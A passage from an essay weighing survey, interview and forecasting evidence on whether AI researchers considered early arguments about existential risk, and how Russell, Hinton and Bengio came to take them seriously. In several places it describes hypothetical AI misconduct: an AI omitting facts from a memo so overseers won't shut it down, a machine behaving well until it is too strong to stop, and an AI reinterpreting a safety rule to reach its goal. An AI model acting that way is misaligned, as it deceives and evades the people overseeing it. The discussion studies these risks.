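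Survey estimates of AI risk could be far off, because answers can depend heavily on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Some of them first saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of the other participants.

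Grace responded to this and other objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. She argued that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and wants to enter a whole number would put 0% or 1%, not 5%. She also noted that respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than those who had not. Both are good points about people with a tiny probability in mind, but they don't help much with people who have no particular number in mind and choose 5% because it sounds small without being rude.

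Results varied among other surveys, which worded their questions differently. A 2019 survey was sent to 2,652 researchers who had published at the same two machine learning conferences. The 524 who replied gave a median probability of 2% for an extremely bad outcome. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, 36% of 327 respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In Karger's forecasting tournament, the AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, compared with 0.38% for "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. The superforecasters knew less about AI but more about forecasting, and it isn't obvious which kind of expertise matters more here.

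Definitions of catastrophe also vary. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's answers between rounds. The panel estimated a 21.5% chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would cause catastrophic harm by late 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as usual. But a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic, so the estimate is very weak evidence about the risk of extinction. The panel was also not a sample of mainstream researchers.

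### Who replied, and who was asking

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the questions in the 2023 AI Impacts survey and declined to answer them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and objected that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would arrive. Tim van Erven answered the survey and later regretted taking part.

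It is fair to object that the question about five outcomes assumed such machines would exist. Someone who thinks they have a 20% chance of ever existing, and a 25% chance of being disastrous if they do, believes the risk is 5% but would answer 25%. However, the three extinction questions did not include this assumption and their medians were no lower, which suggests that the assumption was not inflating the results.

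Dietterich's refusal raises the harder problem of nonresponse. In 2023, 85% of the people the team contacted did not reply, and if worried researchers were much keener to take part, the results would exaggerate the field's concern. Grace and her colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress, offering $50, and sending repeated reminders. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit on seeing the word "extinction". AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents are unlikely to be campaigners, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was the same 5%.

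The 2022 survey is weaker on this count. Only 73% of its respondents finished it, and 559 of the 738 answered the question about outcomes. If everyone who skipped that question would have given less than 10%, the well-known 48% would fall to about 36%, which is still worrying.

In the 2023 survey, about 1,030 of the 18,459 researchers contacted at working addresses gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. That is between 5% and 6% of everyone contacted, even if no one who did not answer would have given it that chance. The true share is surely higher, but this minimum rules out the claim that no serious AI researcher was worried.

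Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on existential risk, funded the research. Grace replied that money for such surveys was easy to find, so she had little reason to please anyone, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then reintroduce it. The anonymised data and all the questions are public, so critics can check them.

### One top worry

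In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as prophets and hides their uncertainty. For their own survey, in June and July 2024, they emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020, and they analysed 4,260 replies. They included an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 written answers into up to three categories each.

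Only 3% of respondents named existential risk, fewer than the 5.1% who named hype. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). A member of the survey team interpreted the results in RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*.

But the question cannot support that conclusion, because a person can take a danger seriously without putting it first. Suppose 100 researchers all think that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and a 95% chance of flooding elections with lies. Asked for their greatest worry, all 100 might write "misinformation". The UCL method would then correctly give 0% as the share of researchers who put existential risk first, and the AI Impacts method would correctly give 5% as the median probability of extinction.

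The AI Impacts survey found much the same priorities, although the two teams reported different parts of them. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and 86% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh in extreme concern.

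The 3% also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. Another 4% named alignment and control, including one respondent who worried about high-stakes decisions by AI "without knowing that is aligned with our interests". That worry is close to the early arguments' fifth premise, that intended goals are hard to specify. Together, the two categories make up at most 7%, about the same share as named jobs. No more than 11% named any single worry, so 3% is low but less unusual than it seems.

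O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Grace puts their rate at 4%, counting only the replies that the team analysed. Both figures are well below the 15% for AI Impacts, and the UCL team paid nobody to take part. Their survey reached a broader population, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. These people may be less inclined to think about superintelligence than researchers who publish at NeurIPS.

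The UCL team also have a point of view. They describe existential risks as speculative and want policymakers to focus on harms the public already cares about. Each team therefore asked questions likely to bring out what it considered important, and neither had to be dishonest to do so.

It is still odd to give human extinction a 5% chance and worry more about fake news. A 5% chance of eight billion deaths means 400 million expected deaths, so a researcher who ranked risks this way and cared equally about every life would have put extinction first. Some may have thought the danger too distant to worry about in 2024, and others may have had in mind a loss of human power well short of extinction. AI Impacts concedes that the wording leaves this unclear. But the simplest explanation is that most people don't base their worries on expected deaths, and that many respondents who answered 5% didn't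 act on that estimate.

### Private opinion and public silence

These surveys give little evidence about whether researchers were privately worried during most of the period of neglect. Michie's forecasts are about dates. Müller and Bostrom's respondents were clearly uneasy in 2012 and 2013, although the AAAI panel had reported "overall comfort" in the field's most recent collective statement. But those respondents may not have been typical of mainstream researchers.

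The 2016 survey is much stronger evidence, but it came two years after Bostrom's book and a year after the first open letter, so the book and letter may have created the concern it recorded. The later surveys make this less likely. Between 2016 and 2023 the arguments gained far more famous supporters and machines became far more capable, yet the median answer stayed at 5%. If those seven years did not change the typical answer, the two years after Bostrom's book probably had not raised it from zero.

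The share of researchers who wanted society to put more into AI safety research did rise, from about half to 70%. Expected dates also changed, though mostly after 2022, and experts may still be adjusting too slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert on its panel expected AI to score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the test's problems soon after the survey closed. In the 1960s, the best-known experts had instead overestimated how fast AI would progress.

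The status explanation predicts a gap between what researchers believe privately and what they say publicly, and the surveys offer some support for it. One result suggests how such a gap could last. In 2023, 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. They were probably thinking of the general public. But a researcher who puts the risk at 5% has a good reason not to bring it up if they assume that anyone who talks about it has misunderstood the field.

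In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Earlier researchers had mostly confined this worry to anonymous surveys. The statement is a petition, so it doesn't show what share of the signatories' colleagues agree.

Those forms may still make the earlier silence look more deliberate than it was. Researchers who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% as everyone else, which is good evidence that campaigners did not distort the survey. It also means that many respondents were answering a question nobody had asked them before, rather than revealing a fear they had kept to themselves.

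## Whether researchers had considered the arguments

A field can sensibly set a warning aside without a full study, as long as somebody has taken a quick look at it. The case that researchers used sound judgement therefore depends on whether they had looked. Probability estimates from large surveys don't settle this, because a person can write down 5% after a few seconds' thought.

Two other signs are more useful. People who have considered an argument can usually say which step they think fails, and hearing it again should not affect them much. Since 2016, several studies have produced evidence about one or the other of these signs.

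### What other people had misunderstood

In its 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, AI Impacts asked some respondents how much of people's concern about future risks from AI was due to "misunderstandings of AI research". Grace (2017) reports that most of the 118 who answered thought the concern was largely due to misunderstandings. Seventy-four of them described the most important misunderstandings. These are the most common categories of answer in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), where one answer could fall into several categories.

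| What people get wrong, according to respondents | Answers, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| They underestimate how far off AGI is at the present rate | 13 |
| They think AI will control us or fight us | 11 |
| They overestimate current AI in other ways | 10 |
| They underestimate the distance to general, open-ended ability | 9 |
| They expect AI to make humans obsolete | 7 |
| They take too much from fiction | 7 |
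| They expect AI to be human-like or sentient | 6 |

Grace thought the three categories about AI's abilities expressed one view, that current systems look impressive in a few examples but often fail on slight variations, and that nobody knows how to get from there to a machine that could go out into the world and "live a successful life as a rat". She wrote that it would be shocking for her to be right if machine learning researchers disagreed with her about the state of their own field, so she tentatively concluded that general AI was further away than she had thought.

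This is Shannon's reason for not worrying, and it was respectable in 2016, but it concerns only when the danger might arrive. Few of the answers seem to address whether goals are hard to specify or whether a machine would resist correction. Five respondents said people wrongly think AI will go outside its programming. Samuel gave Wiener the same reply in 1960, and it misses the point in the same way.

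The wording of the question partly explains this result. Grace admitted that "people's concerns" covered both Stuart Russell's worry about badly chosen objectives and reporters' worries about "killer sex robots". In the same survey, two thirds of those shown Russell's own summary of the argument said it pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance. Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions, so the two groups were not identical, but they came from the same pool. Many researchers apparently thought the popular fear was confused and the technical argument was reasonable. Some may not have realised that the two were related.

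Grace also suspected that researchers had misread the disagreement. Many assumed that a danger decades away was not worth worrying about, so they concluded that anyone who was worried expected dangerous AI soon.

Another result suggests that researchers had seldom discussed the subject with each other, since many didn't realize how much they disagreed. Their forecasts for human-level machines varied enormously, yet more than half guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher.

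### Ninety-seven conversations

Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in February and March 2022. Gates chose 92 at random from submissions to the NeurIPS and ICML conferences and added five on recommendation, according to the project's website, *Interviews*. Of the 97, 76% had heard of AI safety and 41% had heard of AI alignment. The first figure is weak evidence that they knew the early arguments, because researchers also use "AI safety" for work on privacy, fairness and robustness in existing systems.

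Gates then presented two core arguments, using an imaginary AI chief executive. In the first, the AI's owner tells it to maximise profit without exploiting anyone or causing side effects, but nobody can express those wishes exactly in mathematics, so it pursues something slightly different. The second argument describes instrumental convergence without using the term. The AI notices that its plans fail when people shut it down, so if it needs their approval for a one-page memo, it has a reason to leave out whatever might make them refuse.

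Opinion was split on both arguments. Of the 95 people who gave a view on the first, 55 accepted it at some point in the conversation, and 55 of 91 accepted the second. But at least 18 of those who accepted the first argument also rejected it at another point. Thirty people said at some point that AGI would never happen, and nine of them also estimated when it would. Someone who had settled these questions years earlier would be less likely to change their answers within an hour.

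The counts are rough. One person, who knew what the study was about, did most of the sorting and counted interviewees as accepting an argument if they accepted it at any point. Some may also have agreed out of politeness.

Even so, about 30 people who had never heard of AI alignment accepted the first argument. That is slightly more than half of that group, compared with roughly two thirds of those who had heard of it. For many researchers, the main obstacle seems to have been that nobody had presented the argument to them.

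### The objections

The researchers who disagreed gave reasons. By 2014, the early writers had responded to most of the common ones, at least in outline.

| Objection in the interviews | What the early writers had said |
|---|---|
| Normal AI development will solve the problem | Vinge expected competition to favour machines without strict safety rules |
| Humans are badly aligned too | The warnings concerned machines far abler than the people who would have to restrain them |
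| Testing will catch faults before release | Bostrom described a machine that behaves well until it is too strong to stop |
| Designers will not choose such an objective | Bostrom's machine has a modest goal, exactly one million paperclips, and still causes a disaster |
| Alignment need not be perfect | Yudkowsky argued that a rough copy of human values could lead to something worthless |
| People, or other AI systems, will supervise | Wiener and Good both explained why an off switch might not help |

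An objection can still be right after somebody has replied to it. The claim that alignment need not be perfect is probably the best of the six, because a system with slightly wrong goals may do only slight harm, and Yudkowsky's argument against this view was about extremely powerful machines. Testing also works well on systems that cannot tell when they are being tested. But a researcher who had studied the arguments would know these replies and start from them. Someone who says that designers won't choose a dangerous objective has usually assumed that the alignment problem is already solved.

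Gates's interviewees were picked at random and answered a stranger's questions on the spot, so it would be unfair to expect polished rebuttals. It is more telling that LeCun had given Russell much the same answer three years earlier, in 2019, when he said that only a very stupid designer would leave out the safeguards. Prominent sceptics had evidently not worked out a stronger reply that others could use.

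Seventeen interviewees said that misuse of AI worried them more than misaligned AGI, and 11 said that other large-scale risks were more dangerous. A person can reach these judgements about priorities after careful thought, but they do not refute the arguments about AI risk.

### Somebody else's job

Many of the researchers assumed that AI companies, governments or society in general already had suitable safeguards or would produce them in time. Krueger made the same assumption before he joined the field. Garfinkel estimated in 2018 that fewer than a hundred people were working on the problem, which suggests that the assumption was badly wrong.

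When Gates asked about working on alignment, 55 people gave some kind of answer, and Gates counts 13 as potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 wanted to learn more first, or needed a specific research question or some incentive. Those who were not interested said they had other priorities and skills, were not at the forefront of such research, or would need to see examples of the problem in current systems. Gates was less likely to ask people who had rejected the arguments, so actual interest was probably lower.

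Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new in their work. None of the 12 was among the 13 who had expressed interest in alignment research.

Half of the researchers reported that one conversation had a lasting effect on them, which should not have happened if they had already weighed the arguments. This is the best evidence in the interviews that many had not. But Gates asked only for a yes or no, and a "yes" could mean that someone had become more worried, more sceptical or simply more interested. People who had never accepted the first argument were more likely to report a lasting effect than those who had, by roughly 60% to 45%. There was also no comparison group of researchers who spent an hour discussing something else.

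Interviewees who accepted both arguments tended to have higher h-indices, a rough measure of how much other researchers cite someone's papers, and to work at higher-ranked universities. These links are weak and come from a search through many possible correlations. Still, if the arguments contained a mistake that experts could easily see, more accomplished researchers would probably be more sceptical.

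### Knowing the words

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined whether people's estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, informally called "P(doom)", depend on how well they know the subject. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and 111 (about 10%) replied. Respondents rated their knowledge of eight terms on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

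A third of the experts had at most heard of the AI alignment problem. For instrumental convergence, the share was 63% overall and 70% among academics. The abstract's claim that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence does not match the table of results, which implies that 37% knew at least a little about it, and some of the other 63% had heard the term too. In the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well.

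Researchers can also know an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 43% had at most heard of "empirical risk minimisation", the textbook name for fitting a model by reducing its average error on the training data, though most of them presumably did this in their work. And 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, so some accepted roughly what Omohundro had argued without knowing the term for it.

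Answers to other questions suggest that some opinions were not very settled. Of Field's respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19% must have agreed with both statements. The statements can be consistent, since a catastrophe need not involve AGI, but someone who had thought about the early arguments would probably have noticed the tension.

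Field found that the people least familiar with the safety terms were also the least worried. Of those who knew "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always just turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. People who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Knowledge of the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion.

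The link between reading the AI safety literature and worrying about AI risk does not show that the reading causes the worry. Field leans towards that explanation when he suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But the causation could easily run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. A third factor could also produce both, since someone who expects AGI within twenty years is more likely to worry about it and to read about it.

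Another problem is that a small group of safety researchers could account for most of the result. They made up about 9% of the respondents, and Field recruited most of them through a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded his study. They know the vocabulary because it is their job. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the claim that risks are overstated an average of 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics. Suppose they also scored two points higher than everyone else on familiarity with instrumental convergence, and that familiarity scores had a standard deviation of 1.3 across the whole sample (both numbers are invented). The correlation would then be about −0.19 even if knowledge made no difference within either group.

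Field also ran an experiment that avoids these problems. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *WIRED* news story about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents rated the same nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were too small to rule out chance, and the four texts had similar effects.

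This study comes close to the cleanest test of the three explanations, which would be to give people a good restatement of the arguments with no new evidence. The result is only weak evidence against poor presentation as the explanation, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past it, about 22 for each text. With groups that small, Field could have detected only a large effect.

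### Months of argument

A few studies have given people much longer to consider the arguments. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament for superforecasters and experts on various risks. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments over four months of discussion, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other. In an earlier paper, *Forecasting existential risks*, Karger (2023) called this the tournament's most puzzling scientific question, given that the participants had exchanged millions of words.

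Karger and colleagues think it is less puzzling if people mostly look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, especially when the outcome is too far off for a mistake to embarrass them. As evidence, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and overestimated how worried other people were.

The institute then tried a smaller, more intensive format called an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of work in 2023 by 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in the subject. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

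| Median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Each group had changed its original estimate by a fifth, but the groups' estimates still differed by a factor of more than 100. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the arguments.

Ignorance cannot explain this disagreement, because both groups could summarise each other's case well and the sceptics had put in more hours than the concerned group. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that machines would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100 was 90%, slightly higher than the concerned group's 88%. By contrast, the most common reply Grace found in 2016 was that AGI was too far away.

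The two sides disagreed about what would happen afterwards. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The Forecasting Research Institute found that different starting points underlay these disagreements. Sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived, and were more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps.

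So a person can examine the arguments for 80 hours, understand them and still think the danger is tiny. That possibility helps the case for sound judgement, but mainstream researchers can't take much credit for it, because most of these sceptics were professional-standard forecasters from outside AI, doing the kind of work that the field had not done.

The sceptics also said they doubted theoretical arguments but would change their minds in response to demonstrations, such as an independent evaluator finding that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. This fits the sound-judgement explanation, which predicts that their views would change little when someone restated the case and more when the evidence changed.

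Despite their care, the superforecasters badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares the 2022 predictions with events. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. But across all 38 questions with known answers, participants' accuracy had no clear relation to how dangerous they thought AI was in the long run.

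Stalemate also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* studied scholars in other fields who had worked with their opponents. About 34% reported some change in their beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. They rarely abandoned their original theories.

### An evening at Harvard

People who have not yet formed a view may be easier to persuade. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of surveys taken before and after the event.

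Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from the 40–60% band before the event to the 60–80% band afterwards, though 54 of the 89 did not change their answer. Among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

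Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience chose to attend a talk with that title and was very worried before it began. Attendees may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers, in any subject. The median therefore doesn't show what AI researchers think.

The difference between newcomers and experts is more useful, and it fits Gates's interviews, in which many people were hearing the arguments properly for the first time. However, most of the gain may come from hearing one side of a question first. Nobody has checked whether newcomers would move just as far in the other direction after talking to a good sceptic.

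### The missing decades

Nobody collected evidence like this before 2014. Michie's 1972 poll and a later one that Müller and Bostrom mention were both about dates. Kruel's published exchanges with researchers in 2011 and 2012 come closest, but they are individual replies from the very end of the period. The evidence from 2016 onwards is a late substitute for answers to questions that somebody should have asked in 1985 or 2005.

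The substitute evidence also concerns different people. Gates's median interviewee was around 30, and so was about 22 when Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out. The interviews can show what newer researchers had learned from the field, but not what their professors had thought about in the 1990s.

One inference backwards seems reasonable. By 2022 the arguments had been in the field's standard textbook for twelve years, and famous people had been repeating them for eight. If most of a nearly random sample of researchers still hadn't heard of alignment, it is hard to believe that many researchers in 2005 had weighed the same arguments when they were much harder to find. (The word itself is newer than the problem, but Good's and Wiener's versions were no better placed by then.)

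The inference does not apply to the 1960s, when the field was small and its leaders knew the people giving the warnings. Some of the founders, including Samuel and Minsky, had certainly looked at the arguments, but they left their students very little in writing about their conclusions.

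## What changed the minds of researchers who changed them

The founders of AI left little record of what they thought of the early arguments, but a few later researchers have explained why they set the arguments aside and why they later took them seriously. If sound judgement explains the neglect, we would expect more capable machines to have changed their minds. If status explains it, we would expect eminent colleagues to have changed them, and if presentation explains it, a clearer version of the arguments.

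### Stuart Russell

Russell was the first of the well-known converts, though he may not have had to change his mind much. GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) reports that he ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" in the late 1990s and came away thinking that most of the field had no interest in the long-term effects of major advances. He was already asking about those effects about fifteen years before he began speaking publicly about the risk.

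He came to think the question was more urgent. He told GiveWell that the case for putting it off was weaker than it had been five to ten years earlier, because many parts of AI were advancing quickly and companies could earn billions from small improvements. GiveWell's notes were taken within about a year of his first public warnings, so they are better evidence of his reasons than later recollections would be.

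Russell also explained why his colleagues were not discussing the risk. They associated it with science fiction and with people without technical credentials. Some saw talk of it as an attack on their field by people afraid of technology, and most had more immediate problems to work on. But he thought the main obstacle was the lack of a technical framework, and suggested sending about a dozen researchers on a retreat to create one. Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student who took part in the conversation, co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" two years later.

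By 2015 Russell was telling AI researchers a story from physics, which he repeated in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark in the newspapers the next day, went for a walk in irritation, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell argued that AI still needed breakthroughs, but that these "can happen overnight". The story is a good reason not to assume that something is far off because nobody yet knows how to do it, though it is only one example, and physicists have waited decades for breakthroughs in fusion power.

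He also had an answer for people who accepted the danger but thought it was decades away. In slides that the Future of Life Institute published, he imagined a superior alien civilisation emailing humanity to say it would arrive in 30 to 50 years.

### Holden Karnofsky

Karnofsky was a funder, not a researcher, but he had published the most detailed early critique of the Singularity Institute. By 2016 he had made AI risk a priority at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he then led. In an essay that September on three issues where he had changed his mind, he said he had once guessed that AI experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned and weren't bothering to explain them. He had thought his own distinction between tools and agents might be one of those reasons. After getting to know people in machine learning and watching how they received Bostrom's book, he concluded that they had no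 such reasons.

Karnofsky's case is unusual because much of what he learned was about the experts. Their silence had reassured him only while he thought they had an argument to justify it.

### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton accepted much of the case for AI risk years before he became famous for warning about it. At a Royal Society meeting in 2015, a *New Yorker* reporter heard him tell Bostrom that he did not expect AI before 2070 and was "in the camp that is hopeless". He thought governments would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he still did the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The reporter then asked whether people could control an AI, and Hinton replied that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

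MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) already named him, along with Russell and eight others, to show that cranks were not the only people worried about AI.

In May 2023, at 75, Hinton left Google and began to warn the public about AI. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that he did so partly because of his age, but also because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. He had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain. Now, models with far fewer connections than a brain seemed to him to hold a thousand times as much knowledge as any person. When one copy of a model learns something, all the others can have it at once, whereas teaching someone quantum mechanics is "a long, painful process".

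Geoffrey Hinton told The Spectator that PaLM, a Google language model, had shocked him by explaining why a joke was funny (*Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*). He also said he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat". His remarks in 2015 suggest he ignored it without rejecting it. He believed the danger was real but more than fifty years away, and he enjoyed his work.

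Hinton said that a machine might seize control because it would soon realise that more control helps with almost any other goal. Omohundro had made this argument in 2008. Hinton's comparison of brains and computers was newer, but it was about how capable the machines would be.

### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio, who began research in 1986, has written more than any of the others about why he ignored the arguments. In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he wrote that for most of his career AI results seemed so far from human ability that he did not think about harmful uses, and that he paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of AI.

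He had heard the arguments, since he played them down in public and debated them with Krueger after Bostrom's book came out. In The Real AI, Krueger says he thinks many researchers engaged with the subject at that time only because they felt they had to defend their field.

Bengio later read a draft of *Human Compatible*, Russell's 2019 book on the risk. He understood the argument about misaligned goals "intellectually", but still believed that AI research was on a good course and that the existential danger was far in the future. This seriously weakens the view that bad presentation caused the neglect, because an eminent computer scientist had made the case carefully and in technical terms, and a leading deep learning researcher had understood it but carried on as before.

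He gave several reasons for not acting on it. Human-level AI seemed "decades to centuries away", and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening. He expected society to benefit from AI long before it became dangerous. He also assumed that future machines would work so differently from current ones that nobody could yet design safeguards for them. Ng, Brooks and Wang had given much the same reasons.

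When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Bengio first looked for mistakes and found some. Within a month or two he was impressed, because it had largely mastered language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although he thought its makers had probably just used more computing power and more or better data. He had spent over two years on a method that might supply the slow, deliberate reasoning these models lacked. If it worked, they might need little else to reach human-level AI. He cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years.

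He told TIME that his reaction to ChatGPT was "visceral", and it took him all winter and much of the spring to adjust. In March 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. He told WNYC Studios that he feared disruption to democracies in the short term and a loss of control in the coming years.

Bengio was also affected by a talk his colleague Hinton gave at Cambridge that May. Hinton argued that a machine built on the principles of human intelligence would automatically surpass people, because computers can exchange what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster than people can through speech, which carries about 39 bits a second. Bengio had signed the letter two months earlier, so the talk can only have strengthened a concern he already had. As he read more about AI safety, he concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

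He was equally frank about his feelings. He wrote that researchers want to see themselves as good people doing useful work, which leads them to brush such thoughts aside or find comforting arguments. He also wrote that he often thought about his 20-month-old grandchild.

### Answering his former self

In 2023 Bengio also published *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a dialogue in which he wrote a sceptic's questions and answered them. He said he would really like someone to convince him there was no need to worry. Before the dialogue, he asked readers to put probabilities on four statements.

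- **A:** Within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- **B:** If A is true, someone will deliberately give such a system a catastrophic goal.
- **C:** If A is true, someone will instruct such a system in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- **D:** If A happens, followed by B or C, existing defences will protect us.

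The chance of catastrophe is then roughly

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming that neither affects the other. Suppose a reader gives 50% to each of A, B and C, and 80% to D (these numbers are invented). The result is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.2, or 7.5%. A second reader who gives A 1% but agrees about everything else gets 0.15%. Their estimates of the danger differ fifty-fold only because they disagree about when the machines will arrive. Bengio changed his mind about the danger mostly because he changed his estimate of when the machines would arrive.

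The sceptic asks whether anyone could have worked out aircraft safety rules before the Wright brothers flew. "I used to think exactly like this," Bengio replied. He said that AI, with over 100 million people using it, was well past the Wright brothers' stage. He also said that people had proposed controls on atomic power in the 1910s without knowing what form it would take, and that governments adapt slowly. The second answer is better because it would have been just as good in 2010, so it counts against his old position even without ChatGPT.

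The sceptic also pointed out that researchers often solve one problem only to find another behind it. Bengio agreed that this might happen again, but he did not think anyone could rely on it while companies were spending billions of dollars on further progress.

He returned to the subject in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, published in July 2024. Among other things, he disputed the idea that companies will build only well-behaved systems. Suppose developers give an AI a goal, G, and a safety rule, S, written in ordinary language. If the AI can achieve G under every reading of S, the two don't conflict. If it can't, it has a reason to look for a reading that allows G, and a more capable AI will be better at finding one. A company's lawyers do much the same when they look for a way to raise profits within the letter of the law.

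Bengio disagreed with people who expect AI to reach the human level but go no further. He argued that AI would only need to match the best human AI researchers to go further, because a single trained model could then run as hundreds of thousands of tireless copies, all working on better AI.

These mostly restate points that Good, Wiener and Russell had made. Bengio's more distinctive claim is that the high stakes shift the burden of proof, so he wanted very strong evidence before concluding that there was nothing to worry about. This rule is reasonable only if the basic case for danger is already plausible, as Bengio thinks it is. Otherwise it demands too much, since nobody can supply such evidence about machines that do not exist, and it would apply to any imaginable disaster.

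In his August 2023 essay he illustrated the rule with two physicists. In 1939, Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10% and thought the conservative response was to play it down, while Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Fermi's kind of caution suits a scientist deciding what to publish, but someone deciding what to prepare for is better served by Szilard's.

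### Douglas Hofstadter

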